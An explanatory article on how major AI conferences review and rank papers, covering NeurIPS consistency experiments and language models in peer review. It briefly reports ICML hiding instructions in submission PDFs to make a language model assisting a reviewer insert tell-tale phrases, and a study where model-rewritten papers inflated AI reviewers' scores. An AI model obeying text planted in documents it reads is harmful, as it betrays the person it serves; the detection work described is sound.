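# AI conferences, venue rankings and what counts as leading research

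## What the AI conferences are and why computer science relies on them

Researchers in artificial intelligence publish most of their leading work at a few large conferences. In most sciences, researchers send their articles to journals and go to conferences to talk about them, but computer scientists usually send their articles to the conference itself. Other researchers review each paper, the organisers accept or reject it, and the accepted papers appear together in a permanent collection called the proceedings. Five conferences (IJCAI, AAAI, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) take papers from across artificial intelligence or across machine learning, the branch in which programs learn from data. Employers, funders and other researchers treat acceptance there as a mark of quality, so people rank venues (the conferences and journals that publish papers) and argue about the rankings.

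The term "conference paper" misleads people from other fields. Freyne and colleagues (2010) explain in *Relative Status of Journal and Conference Publications in Computer Science* that conference papers elsewhere are usually extended abstracts that get little scrutiny. In those fields, only journal articles are archival, meaning they form the permanent record of the work. In computer science, authors submit a full paper, three to five outside reviewers assess it, and the accepted version is normally the archival one. Some authors later write a longer journal version, but many never do. Universities and funders often count only journal articles when they compare people across disciplines, so computer scientists get no credit for much of what they have written.

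### The five conferences

The oldest of the AI conferences is the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), which covers the whole field. It first met in Washington, D.C., on 7–9 May 1969, according to IJCAI's *Proceedings of the First International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (1969). A non-profit corporation founded the same year runs it with the host country's AI societies. The conference met only in odd-numbered years until 2016, when it became annual. In 2026 it met in Bremen jointly with ECAI, the European AI conference. AI research has also continued to appear in journals, including *Artificial Intelligence*, whose editorial work the corporation hosts.

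The American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) soon added its own conference. It first met at Stanford in August 1980, and AAAI planned to hold it every year that IJCAI did not come to North America. In the brochure for the first meeting, AAAI (1980) asked for papers of 1,000 to 2,000 words, allowed each author only one, and promised an answer within a month of the deadline. The proceedings gave each paper three pages so that authors could still publish the full version elsewhere, and charged $100 for each extra page. This was still fairly close to the custom in other sciences. Today the society, renamed the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, publishes peer-reviewed proceedings that anyone can read for free. AAAI's *About the Journal* lists seven years in which the conference merged with IJCAI's, most recently 2009. The next meeting, which AAAI counts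 as its forty-first, is in Montréal in February 2027. Like IJCAI, it accepts both theoretical and applied work from all areas of AI.

NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, initially focused on neural networks, which are programs loosely modelled on the brain. Yaser Abu-Mostafa and Ed Posner of Caltech organised the first one in Denver in November 1987, according to Caltech Magazine's *How Caltech Launched a Leading AI Conference*. The information theory group of the IEEE, a professional association of engineers, sponsored it. Abu-Mostafa says in Caltech's *The first NIPS (now NeurIPS)* that this is why the title includes "Information Processing" rather than "Computation". Much later, the organisers replaced the original acronym, NIPS, because of its unfortunate connotations. A non-profit foundation runs the conference every year, and NeurIPS (2025) now describes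 its subject as artificial intelligence and machine learning in general. The fortieth edition runs from 6 to 12 December 2026 in Sydney, with satellite meetings in Atlanta and Paris.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) grew out of a workshop in Pittsburgh in 1980. The International Machine Learning Society's *Previous ICML Conferences* lists two more workshops, in 1983 and 1985, and then one meeting a year from 1987. The tenth meeting, in 1993, was the first to be called a "conference". The society is a non-profit whose main activity is coordinating ICML, which takes papers from every part of machine learning.

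ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, is the youngest. Bengio and LeCun (2013), in *International Conference on Learning Representations 2013*, explained that people working on representation learning had no common venue. Representation learning, which most people now call deep learning, covers methods for learning automatically which features of raw data matter. The first meeting was in Scottsdale, Arizona, in May 2013, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun as general chairs, and ICLR has met annually since. ICLR invites papers "from all areas of machine learning" for its fifteenth meeting, in 2027, so its scope is now largely the same as that of ICML and NeurIPS.

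### Who decides, and what the terms mean

A temporary hierarchy of researchers, most of them volunteers, manages the reviewing for a conference. The general chair is responsible for the whole event. Program chairs set the rules for submissions and make the final decisions on papers. Below them, area chairs, who are senior researchers, each oversee the reviews of a set of papers and recommend a decision on each paper. Reviewers read the papers and write the reviews. Together these people make up the program committee.

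Conference review is fast. At ICLR 2027, for example, it takes less than three months. Authors had to submit full papers by 25 September 2026. They received their reviews on 5 November and had two weeks to discuss them with the reviewers. Reviewers and area chairs then confer until 16 December, when decisions go out. Conference chairs reject some papers without full peer review, which is called desk rejection. The acceptance rate, which is the share of submitted papers that are accepted, is the number people quote most often as evidence that a conference is selective.

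ICLR's review is double-blind, meaning that reviewers and authors cannot see each other's names. But ICLR also lets authors post their papers on arXiv, a free public archive of preprints (manuscripts shared before peer review), so a reviewer who searches for a paper's title may well find out who wrote it.

In its *Call for Papers* for the first conference, in 2013, ICLR had gone further and told authors to post their papers on arXiv first, then register them on OpenReview, a website that shows papers and their reviews to the public. Anonymous reviewers published their reports there, anyone could comment under their real name, and authors could revise as often as they liked before the committee decided. A rejected paper counted as non-archival, so its authors could submit it elsewhere, but the reviews stayed online. ICLR has kept part of this system. Every submission stays public with the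 authors' names attached, even if it is rejected or withdrawn, and ICLR warns newcomers about this.

Researchers present their accepted papers at the meeting. Most get a poster, and stand beside a printed sheet in a hall to explain the work to whoever stops. A small number give a talk, called an oral. A spotlight is more selective than a poster but less selective than an oral. At the first NeurIPS, Abu-Mostafa wanted posters to have the same standing as talks, and presented his only paper as a poster to show that he meant it.

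Ordinary research papers go through the main track. NeurIPS's *2026 Conference* page has separate calls for evaluations and datasets, for position papers (which argue for a view) and for competitions, among others. Workshops are smaller meetings on a single topic, usually attached to the conference. Their review tends to be lighter, and authors can often publish the same work elsewhere afterwards. "A paper at NeurIPS" can therefore mean several things, so someone reading a CV should check which track or workshop accepted the paper.

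### Why conferences and not journals

By the 1990s computer scientists published at conferences, but the university committees that decided on promotion and tenure counted journal articles. The Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents North American departments and laboratories, sided with the researchers in a memo that its board approved in August 1999, *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure*. In it, David Patterson, Lawrence Snyder and Jeffrey Ullman argued that a conference paper reached print in seven months, compared with one to two years for a journal article. It also received four or five reviews, compared with two or three for a journal article, and its authors could present the work to their peers in person. They conceded that page limits were tight and that authors had little time to polish. Their argument was mainly about experimentalists,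 who build systems and measure them. Theorists, whose work resembles mathematics, had a long tradition of extending their conference papers for journals.

Speed and thorough review may justify computer science's reliance on conferences, but they don't explain why it took hold where it did. Physics and neuroscience also move fast, yet both kept their journals, as did computer scientists in Europe and Asia at first. Jonathan Grudin of Microsoft Research, who makes this point in *Conferences, Community, and Technology*, attributes the reliance on conferences to word processors and the sales policy of one American society.

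Until the 1980s, conference proceedings needed costly typesetting, and few were ready in time for the meeting. Then authors began to produce presentable pages themselves. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a non-profit society that organised many of the major conferences, printed far more copies than there were attendees, marketed the surplus to libraries and sold single volumes cheaply by mail for years afterwards. Conference papers were now permanent and easy to get, which had been the purpose of publishing in a journal. This gave authors and organisers reason to raise standards. CHI, the main conference on human–computer interaction, grew out of a 1982 meeting that accepted 45% of submissions. Its median acceptance rate was 27% over its first thirteen years and 22% over the next thirteen. ACM and IEEE had let authors republish conference papers in journals, but eventually began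 to discourage this as self-plagiarism.

Grudin's numbers come from one conference, and he admits that his evidence is correlational. Still, his account fits the geographic pattern, which speed alone does not explain. In Europe and Asia, no society sold old proceedings cheaply, so researchers who wanted their work to keep being read still had to publish it in a journal afterward.

Ten years after the memo, Vardi (2009), the editor of ACM's magazine, asked in *Conferences vs. Journals in Computing Research* whether the field had made a mistake by treating conferences as the primary place to publish. He knew of no other science that did so. His main worry was peer review. Program committees work under extreme time pressure, so he thought their reviews fell short of careful refereeing, and the journal versions that were supposed to receive it rarely appeared. He also rejected speed as a reason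 to prefer conferences, since physicists spread results quickly through arXiv and the journal *Science* typically decided on a submission in two months.

The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow went further in the same magazine a few months later. He argued that conferences had become a way to rate papers and people, and were failing at their proper job of bringing researchers together because few could afford to attend without a paper to present. He wanted researchers to spread results through online archives and build reputations through journals, and he wanted conferences to accept every reasonable paper. Vardi reported in *Revisiting the Publication Culture in Computing Research* that most reactions to the two pieces were sympathetic. One objector pointed out that computing journals often took a year or more to decide on a paper. Vardi agreed that journals were slow and blamed researchers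 for meeting conference deadlines but putting off journal reviews.

Barak, another theorist, later made the best defence of conferences in *Computer Science Should Stay Young*. If researchers write X papers a year and are willing to spend Y hours reviewing them, Barak reasoned, each paper gets Y/X hours on average, whether it goes to a conference or a journal. That seems broadly right, though when three committees reject a paper in turn, its share of the hours goes on three first readings. Barak also distinguished between two jobs of peer review. Conferences are good at picking out work of broad interest, because a panel compares many papers side by side and its membership changes from year to year. Journals are better at checking that a paper is correct and complete, because reviewer and author can go back and forth. On this view, acceptance at a conference is mostly evidence that a panel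 found the paper interesting.

Freyne and colleagues used citations to compare the standing of conferences and journals. In 2008 they counted how often work on Google Scholar had cited 8,764 papers on AI and machine learning, which came from 15 conferences and 15 journals of about 2000 to 2003. Their scores for the journals had a correlation of 0.86 with the established impact factor, which is the average number of citations that a journal's papers from the previous two years receive in a year. AAAI had the highest score of the conferences, at 20, and IJCAI scored 17. Middle-ranking journals scored between 8 and 19, and the leading ones 30 or more. The best conferences therefore matched mid-ranking journals and beat those in the bottom half. This shows that a committee that ignores conference papers misses important work, but it doesn't support the 1999 memo's claim that conferences are superior.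 The sample also predates the rise of deep learning, and NeurIPS has since overtaken AAAI and IJCAI in standing.

Rejection rate, a popular shortcut for judging conferences, only roughly predicted citation scores in the same data. Across 23 conference meetings, the correlation between the two was 0.54, so selectivity accounted for less than a third of the variation in scores. AAAI and its European counterpart ECAI were about equally selective, yet AAAI scored 20 and ECAI scored 7.

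Computer science continues to rely on conferences despite these criticisms. Amato, Daescu and colleagues (2025), in *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers*, still advise universities on behalf of the CRA that conferences are the primary venue and stand "on par with or preferred to journals". Some subfields have moved to a mixed model, in which a journal reviews the paper before its authors present it at a conference. But speed is largely no longer a reason to prefer conferences. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!*, observe that AI papers are now often out of date by the time their authors present them, because the research moves faster than a yearly calendar. Readers can get the result from the preprint months earlier, so apart from the meeting itself, a conference mainly adds the decision to accept or reject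 the paper.

### Papers, venues and departments

Talk of "top" research tends to blur the rankings of papers, venues and university departments. Program committees sort papers by accepting or rejecting them and choosing a few for talks. Venue rankings come from panels of academics or from citation counts. Websites such as CSRankings rank departments by counting the papers their faculty publish at selected venues. A department's position therefore depends on which venues are counted and on thousands of committee decisions about individual papers.

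The weakest step in judging research by venue is inferring a paper's quality from where it appeared. Patterson, Snyder and Ullman warned in 1999 that strong papers appear in lesser venues and that not every paper in a strong venue matters much. They called the venue a "useful, but not definitive" guide. Amato, Daescu and colleagues repeated that phrase in the CRA's newest advice to hiring committees, *Hiring and Promotion Guidance for Computing Researchers* (2025).

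## How a paper is selected, and how often a second committee agrees

In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent some papers to two separate committees to test how much a decision depends on which reviewers and chairs handle the paper. Each time, the second committee rejected about half of the papers the first had accepted. In 2021, the committees agreed even less about which papers deserved a spotlight or oral presentation.

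### From submission to decision

NeurIPS authors upload a single PDF without their names. The main text can be up to nine pages long, followed by references, appendices and a checklist on research practice. The *Main Track Handbook* (NeurIPS, 2026) warns that the conference rejects papers without review if they reveal their authors, and may do the same if they exceed the page limit or shrink the margins. Some conferences now check references too. In 2026 ICLR searched its submissions for made-up references, which language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) tend to produce. At least three people looked at each suspect paper, and the chairs rejected every paper with a confirmed fabrication without further review.

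Reviewers then bid on papers by marking the ones they would like to review, and the organisers use the bids to assign papers. Nobody may handle a paper by a relative, a doctoral adviser or student, a co-author from the past three years, or someone from an institution where they worked in that time. NeurIPS says that a few reviewers have bid deceptively, and it rejects all papers by authors and reviewers it catches colluding. Many reviewers are also authors. According to Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, each ICML paper must name a reciprocal reviewer, an author who reviews other submissions in return. At NeurIPS, authors who owe reviews can't read the reviews of their own papers until they submit the ones they owe or the last two days of the reply period begin.

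Each reviewer judges whether the paper is technically sound, clear, significant and original. How these criteria apply depends on the type of paper. NeurIPS doesn't require experiments in a theory paper, for example, but it expects a negative result to be surprising. Reviewers also give an overall score and state how confident they are in it. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reproduces the 2014 NeurIPS scale, which ran from 1 to 10. A 6 meant that the reviewer leaned towards acceptance but that leaving the paper out "would be no great loss". Reviewers don't have to match the conference's acceptance rate, so a reviewer can recommend every paper they are assigned. ICML asks authors with several submissions to rank them, and alerts area chairs when an author's ranking differs widely from the reviewers' scores.

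NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* describes a step that the conference piloted in 2026. Before the authors reply to the reviews, the area chair writes a short meta-review that sums up the reviews and weighs them. The chair may say that the paper is heading for acceptance, or for rejection unless the reviewers badly misread it. Most often, the chair lists the concerns that the authors need to answer, and they can ignore the rest.

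Authors then have up to 10,000 characters to answer each review. They can report new results, but NeurIPS doesn't let them revise the paper at this stage. Reviewers and the area chair discuss the answers with the authors and then confer in private. The replies may not achieve much. Wei, Holt and colleagues (2026) found in *The ML Community Must Build an AI-Augmented Peer-Review Ecosystem* that most reviewers at ICLR from 2019 to 2025 never answered the authors, though some may have changed their scores without replying.

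After the area chair recommends a decision, senior area chairs, who each oversee several area chairs, help the program chairs decide on borderline papers. The chairs rarely overrule reviewers who all agree. At NeurIPS 2021, senior area chairs and program chairs jointly chose the orals and spotlights, considering how widely each paper would appeal as well as its scores. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023), written by that year's program chairs, reports 55 orals and 260 spotlights among 2,334 accepted papers. After decisions are made, NeurIPS publishes the reviews of every accepted paper without the reviewers' names. Authors can choose to make the reviews of their rejected papers public too.

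An acceptance rate depends on which papers the organisers count. ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions for 2026. It desk-rejected 779, authors withdrew 5,042, and the committee accepted 5,355 and rejected 8,408 (these add up to slightly more than the total). ICLR reports that it accepted 27.4% of all valid submissions. It accepted 39% of the papers that were neither withdrawn nor desk-rejected.

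Midway through the discussion period before those decisions, someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview and released the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs for many submissions. Reports of threats and attempted collusion followed. ICLR restored all scores to what they had been before the authors replied, froze the discussion and gave each paper a new area chair, who had to estimate how the discussion would have ended. The chairs found that decisions followed reviewers' opinions about as closely as in earlier years.

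AAAI splits the process into two phases. For its 2026 meeting, it asked for two human reviews of each paper between 12 August and 1 September 2025, and sent out the first rejections on 15 September. Only the remaining papers got more human reviews, and only their authors could reply. This saves reviewers' time, but if a reviewer misreads a paper in the first phase, its authors can't point this out before it is rejected.

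### The same papers, two committees

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence ran the first experiment as program chairs in 2014. They picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and divided the reviewers into two groups, which reviewed those papers independently. Reviewers didn't know which papers were duplicates, but area chairs did. In 2021 Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment with more papers. They copied a tenth of the submissions and gave each copy its own reviewers, area chair and senior area chair, none of whom knew about the experiment. In both years the conference generally accepted a paper if either committee recommended accepting it, though in 2021 it could still reject a paper with a fatal flaw.

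| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the analysis | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Share of papers with a split decision | 26% | 23% |
| Expected share if both chose at random | 37.5% | 35% |
| Share of accepted papers that the other committee didn't accept | 49% | 51% |

The 580 papers include 118 that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews. The random figures assume that each committee accepts a share *p* of papers at random, so the two disagree on 2*p*(1 − *p*) of them. Real committees disagreed about a third less often.

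Suppose two committees read the same 100 papers and each accepts 25. If half of the papers on one list are also on the other, the committees share about 12. Each accepts about 13 that the other rejects, and both reject the remaining 62. Committees picking at random would share about 6, or half as many. But of the 38 papers that at least one committee accepts, 26 are accepted by only one.

The figure of one half is uncertain for 2014 because so few papers were involved. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that between 38% and 64% of accepted papers would survive a second review. The 2021 experiment, with five times as many papers, gave almost the same result. It was flawed because some authors favored the copy with the better reviews, and for 50 papers they commented only on the copy with the higher score. The conference accepted only two of those papers, though, so this can't explain much of the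 disagreement.

The 2021 committees agreed far less about which papers were best. One chose 29 of the 882 for an oral or a spotlight and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Random picks would have shared about one. A spotlight from one committee didn't make a paper more likely to be accepted by the other. Between them, the committees awarded 48 spotlights, and the other committee rejected the paper in 26 cases (54%), compared with 51% for posters. The other committee accepted all six orals, but only as posters. These numbers are small, but they give little reason to treat a spotlight as a higher grade of acceptance.

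### Why committees disagree

Cortes and Lawrence estimated how much of a review score is personal opinion. They modelled each score as *f* + *b* + *e*, where *f* is the paper's quality as all reviewers see it, *b* is how generous the reviewer generally is, and *e* is that reviewer's own opinion of the paper. When they fitted the model to about 6,000 scores, the variances were 1.28 for *f*, 1.27 for *e* and 0.24 for *b*. After correcting for generosity, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers didn't share.

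The estimate that half of the variation in scores is shared between reviewers may be too optimistic. If it were right, averaging three reviews would cancel much of the personal opinion, and the two committees' average scores would have a correlation of about 0.75. The actual correlation was 0.55. One likely reason for the gap is that reviewers of the same paper read each other's comments and move their scores closer together. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, points out that a statistical model will wrongly count this agreement as a sign of the paper's quality.

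The authors' replies and the discussion barely brought the 2021 committees closer together. The correlation between their average scores was 0.575 when authors first saw the reviews and 0.586 at the end. Beygelzimer and colleagues also showed area chairs and senior area chairs the other committee's reviews of papers on which the committees had disagreed, and asked what had happened. They received answers about 99 of the 203 papers. The chair called the paper borderline in 48% of the answers, stood by the original decision in 45%, and conceded that the other committee was right in only 7%. Sometimes one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

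In a survey the chairs ran the same year, co-authors who had written several papers together disagreed on which paper was better in about a third of cases. Some of the disagreement between committees probably reflects different views of what makes research good, which more careful reviewing wouldn't remove.

There is little sign that review has become more random as the conferences have grown, though many researchers believe it has. NeurIPS received more than five times as many submissions in 2021 as in 2014, but its committees disagreed about equally often in both years. Huang simulated second committees from the public scores of 36,113 ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025, and estimated that they would have reversed 20–25% of decisions, with no robust trend over time. The method probably underestimates disagreement. When Huang tested it against the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, excluding withdrawn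 papers, it predicted 21.9% disagreement, while the actual rate was 26.6%.

### Does review at least screen out weak papers?

Seven years after the 2014 review, Cortes and Lawrence looked up how often other work had cited the submissions. They concluded that the review was "good for identifying poor papers, but poor for identifying good papers". Among the 414 accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no detectable relation to citations, with a correlation of 0.05. Among the 680 rejected papers that they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. For accepted papers, reviewers' confidence predicted citations better than their scores did, with a correlation of 0.25, perhaps because clear papers both reassure reviewers and attract readers.

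The committees' split decisions don't support this defence, because each is an acceptance by one committee and a rejection by the other, so counting them can't show that reviewers are better at one than the other. In 2014, a second committee repeated about 83% of rejections and only half of acceptances, but conferences reject most papers, so two committees that drew lots would also repeat about 75% of rejections. In 2021, committees reversed 51% of acceptances, compared with 77% by chance, and 15% of rejections, compared with 23% by chance, so both rates were about a third lower than chance.

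The citation evidence is weak, since a correlation of 0.22 means that scores explain about 5% of the variation in citations (on a logarithmic scale). Nearly all accepted papers had scored well, and a correlation shrinks when one of the two quantities barely varies. Rejected papers with higher scores may also have found better venues later, which would have brought them more readers. Reviewers also rejected some very influential work. The most cited rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

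A better test is to vary how strict the conference is. Beygelzimer and colleagues removed the posters that area chairs had marked as possible rejections, which lowered the acceptance rate to 16%. The committees' lists then overlapped less, as short lists always do, but they also beat chance by only 25%, down from 35%. Adding the rejected papers that had come close instead raised the rate to 34%, and the committees again beat chance by 35%. Reviewers could therefore separate the bottom two-thirds from the rest about as consistently as they drew the actual line, but they were less consistent at picking out a smaller group at the top. This fits the defence, although it doesn't show that reviewers are especially good at spotting weak papers.

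Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026), in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, estimate the chance of acceptance for papers of different quality, using a statistical model of reviewing matched to the two NeurIPS experiments. In the model, a paper in the bottom half of submissions has a 5% chance of acceptance. The chance is 51% for a paper ranked between the top 10% and the top 25%, 74% between the top 3% and the top 10%, and 98% in the top 0.5%. So review keeps out most weak papers and accepts nearly all of the very best, and luck matters most in between. Because the bottom half is so large, it still supplies about one in ten accepted papers. With eight reviews per paper instead of three, the chance for a paper between the top 3% and the top 10% would rise from 74% to 90%, but reviewing would take nearly three times as many hours.

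In this model, "quality" means only what readers' judgments have in common. Two committees could agree because they share a bias, for example towards well-known institutions. Cortes and Lawrence imagine a conference that accepts papers based on how many references they contain. Its decisions would be perfectly consistent but useless for identifying good research.

### What an employer can infer from one decision

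An employer learns only a little from one acceptance on a CV. In the example of 100 papers, a second committee would accept about half of the papers that the first accepted, and 13 of the 75 (17%) that it rejected. An accepted paper is therefore about three times as likely as a rejected one to be accepted by new reviewers. That isn't enough to prefer one candidate to another because of a single paper, and a spotlight adds very little evidence.

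A single rejection is weak evidence too. Most papers get rejected, including about half of those ranked between the top 10% and the top 25% in the model by Arbuzov and colleagues. Many rejected papers soon appear elsewhere. Of the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014, Cortes and Lawrence found 427 in other venues, including 72 at AAAI and 33 at ICML. Employers usually see only the eventual acceptance and don't know how many attempts it took, so a publication list partly measures persistence. A paper with an even chance at each conference has an 88% chance of getting in within three attempts, if the decisions are independent.

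Luck averages out over many papers, so a long record is more informative than a short one. This is why Cortes and Lawrence warn against counting papers at leading conferences to judge people early in their careers, or in company performance reviews that cover a short period. Employers can also read the papers and, for NeurIPS and ICLR, usually the reviews.

### Language models as reviewers

Reviewers now use language models widely, whether or not the conference allows it. For *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) worked with ICML 2026 to test whether rules on language models affect decisions. ICML's strict rule banned the models, while its lenient rule let reviewers use them to understand a paper or polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Authors could insist on the strict rule, and did so for 29% of papers. The organisers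 moved a random tenth of the other 16,877 papers to the strict rule and compared them with the rest.

The rule made almost no difference to the outcome. ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers under the strict rule and 26.5% under the lenient one, and average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a scale from 1 to 6. Reviews were about 7% longer under the lenient rule, and area chairs rated them very slightly better. Among 940 papers that each had at least one reviewer randomly assigned to each rule, scores and area chairs' ratings were the same under both rules.

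Many reviewers broke the two rules that this experiment compared. ICML hid instructions in the PDFs so that a language model asked to help with a review would insert two specific phrases. It caught 398 reciprocal reviewers this way and desk-rejected 497 of their submissions. In an anonymous survey of 1,486 participants, 22.5% of reviewers under the strict rule admitted to using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the lenient rule admitted to a use that rule forbade. The rules still had some effect, since a detector of machine-written text classed 52% of sampled reviews as human-written for papers under the strict rule and 37% for papers under the lenient one. Equal acceptance rates also don't show that the two rules would select the same papers. ICML didn't send papers to two full committees, so nobody knows whether language models make its decisions more or less consistent.

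*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how AAAI used AI to generate one official, clearly labelled review for each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review for its 2026 meeting. The system examined each paper in five steps, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to check the mathematics and search the web for related work, and it then criticised and revised its own draft. Generating all the reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper. The reviews contained no scores and didn't replace any human reviewers.

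Authors and committee members submitted 5,834 survey responses. On average, they rated the machine's reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, most clearly for finding technical errors. They also thought the machine's reviews focused more on minor issues and contained more technical errors. Only 14% of the committee members who responded said the machine's review had changed their view of the paper. Respondents were self-selected, and their opinions don't show whether the reviews were right. The team separately planted errors in published papers, and its system caught substantially more of them than a language model with a simple prompt. But because every paper in full review got a machine review, the pilot can't show whether these reviews led to better decisions.

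In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) argue that current AI systems shouldn't write reviews at all. One objection is that machine reviews are too alike. For 60 ICLR papers, they measured the similarity between reviews of the same paper, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Human reviews scored 0.81 and machine reviews 0.88. Having several reviewers is useful because they notice different things, so near-identical reviews add little. The other objection is that authors can game machine reviewers. When a language model rewrote papers without adding any new research, the machine reviewers' scores rose by 0.45 points on average.

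They also found that human scores predicted ICLR's decisions better than machine scores did. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, average human scores ranked the accepted one higher 82% of the time, and average machine scores did so 71% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because ICLR had told area chairs which reviews two detectors had flagged as entirely machine-written, and the chairs may have ignored those scores.

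Machine reviewers can also accept far too many papers. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes a study in which six OpenAI models reviewed 137 papers from a 2017 conference on language processing. Four accepted nearly all of them, and the other two, including GPT-5, accepted about two-thirds. The conference had accepted less than a quarter. The researchers hadn't given the models a target acceptance rate, and newer models may be stricter. AAAI avoided the problem by leaving scores out of its machine reviews.

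NeurIPS designed a more direct test for 2026. For each paper, it randomly assigns reviewers who agree to take part to work alone, with a language model they can use freely, or with one that comes with structured guidance. Area chairs then rate the reviews without knowing which kind they are reading.

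## How conferences signal which research matters

Besides accepting or rejecting papers, conference organisers influence what people work on by listing topics in the call for papers, opening separate tracks, telling reviewers what to reward, and choosing a few accepted papers for talks and prizes. Authors can adapt a paper to the call, the tracks and the review criteria before they submit it. Talks and prizes come after acceptance, but they show authors what to aim for next time.

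### Topics and the people who judge them

A conference's list of topics is the weakest of these signals because it excludes almost nothing. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* lists 21 topics, from optimisation and computer vision to machine learning for sustainability, and also invites work that fits none of them.

An author's choice of subject affects who judges the paper. In 2026 NeurIPS tried to give each area chair papers from a single subject area, so chairs mostly compare papers on similar subjects. The conference also warned chairs that unfashionable subjects often get unfair treatment, which helps papers on mainstream approaches. It told them to correct for this and to remember that a new approach can't match the best existing results straight away.

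Popular topics in AI research change quickly. Kim, Lee and Lee (2025), in *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards*, found that on average 17% of the top 20 keywords at a major AI conference change each year, which is three or four keywords. The NeurIPS program chairs write in *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) that even experienced reviewers may struggle with a new topic while its community of experts is still forming. Reviewers may therefore lack interest in papers on old subjects or the expertise to judge papers on new ones.

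Area chairs have a lot of influence over which papers a conference accepts. At NeurIPS 2025, many of them argued for papers that reviewers disliked, and the program chairs often agreed. Others found serious problems that reviewers had missed, and the conference rejected those papers despite their high scores. NeurIPS had grown so much that it had to appoint more self-nominated area chairs, many of them new to the role. It still accepted 5,290 of 21,575 papers, or 24.5%, about the same share as in previous years.

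### Different criteria for different kinds of paper

For its 2026 meeting, NeurIPS (2026) asked main-track authors to choose one of five contribution types for each paper. Reviewers fill in the same form for every type, but the conference tells them to interpret the form's criteria differently for each.

| Contribution type | What the paper mainly offers | What NeurIPS tells reviewers |
|---|---|---|
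| General | Anything that doesn't fit another type | New insight into existing methods can count as original |
| Theory | Analysis and proofs | Check the core arguments, and don't penalise a lack of experiments |
| Use-Inspired | An approach designed for a specific real-world need | The need must already exist outside the NeurIPS community |
| Concept & Feasibility | A very new idea, too big to validate in one paper | Expect strong support, and set a high bar for originality and significance |
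| Negative Results | An understanding of why something fails or can't be done | The result must contradict a popular belief and change how people see an important question |

NeurIPS's paper types are meant to stop reviewers from judging every paper by whether a new method beats old ones on a standard test. A Use-Inspired paper, for example, can combine existing methods, as long as its authors explain why their choices work. NeurIPS encourages reviewers to accept unusual datasets that suit the problem. It also expects authors to compare their method with the methods that people in the problem's field already use, even if those involve no machine learning. One of its example papers estimates forest canopy height with existing models, but its authors worked out what makes this kind of data special and adapted the training to it.

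A negative result has to be original as well as rigorous, clear and important. NeurIPS gives the example of a proof that a linear classifier, which separates two groups of data with a straight line, can't reproduce a curved boundary. The proof meets the other criteria but isn't original, because readers already know the result or would expect it. If an experiment didn't work, authors also have to explain why with careful experiments or proofs.

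As an example of Concept & Feasibility, NeurIPS cites a 2017 paper on capsule networks, a new design for neural networks. The paper tested the design on tasks built from a collection of handwritten digits and didn't try to explore everything it could do. Capsule networks never replaced the standard designs, so NeurIPS apparently wants reviewers to reward a promising idea even if it may not work out.

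Authors have to choose a paper's type carefully, because nobody can change it after submission. NeurIPS expects most papers to be General, and its stated high bar for risky ideas and negative results gives authors of such papers a reason to choose General too. The new criteria matter only if reviewers apply them. Each reviewer has to select the paper's type on the form to confirm that they have read the guidance, which is weak assurance. Area chairs are supposed to check whether the reviews follow it.

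### What separate tracks reward

A separate track has its own chairs and criteria, so it can reward work that main-track reviewers tend to undervalue. NeurIPS had a track for datasets and benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing systems. In 2026 it renamed that track the Evaluations & Datasets Track and widened its scope to any study of how people test AI systems. The track's chairs explain that as models become more alike and easier to obtain, researchers' conclusions depend more on how they test those models (NeurIPS, 2026).

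These papers don't need to present a new model or beat earlier results. They can show that a popular benchmark is flawed, repeat someone else's evaluation, or study whether models have become too closely fitted to a test. However large a new dataset is, NeurIPS requires the paper to explain which claims the data can support, under what assumptions, and how others should assess models built with it. If the main contribution is software such as a benchmark suite, NeurIPS also requires the code at submission so that reviewers can inspect it.

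The NeurIPS evaluation track aims to be as strict as the main track, and its papers appear in the same proceedings. Both tracks accept negative results, but only the main track explicitly warns that the bar for them is high. In one example, NeurIPS places a medical AI paper with a negative result and a practical use in the evaluation track because the paper is mainly about evaluation. Researchers with a negative result about evaluation therefore have a good reason to submit it there.

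Position papers got their own NeurIPS track in 2025. The track received nearly 700 submissions and accepted 40, about 8% of the 496 left after withdrawals and desk rejections (NeurIPS, 2025). This was a third of the main track's rate. The chairs had decided to accept few papers so that they could give each author more attention and help with presenting the argument, so the lower rate doesn't show that the accepted papers were better. They turned down some papers with high scores. They also turned down some with high technical merit because only specialists would be able to discuss them, so acceptance depended partly on how many people might join the debate.

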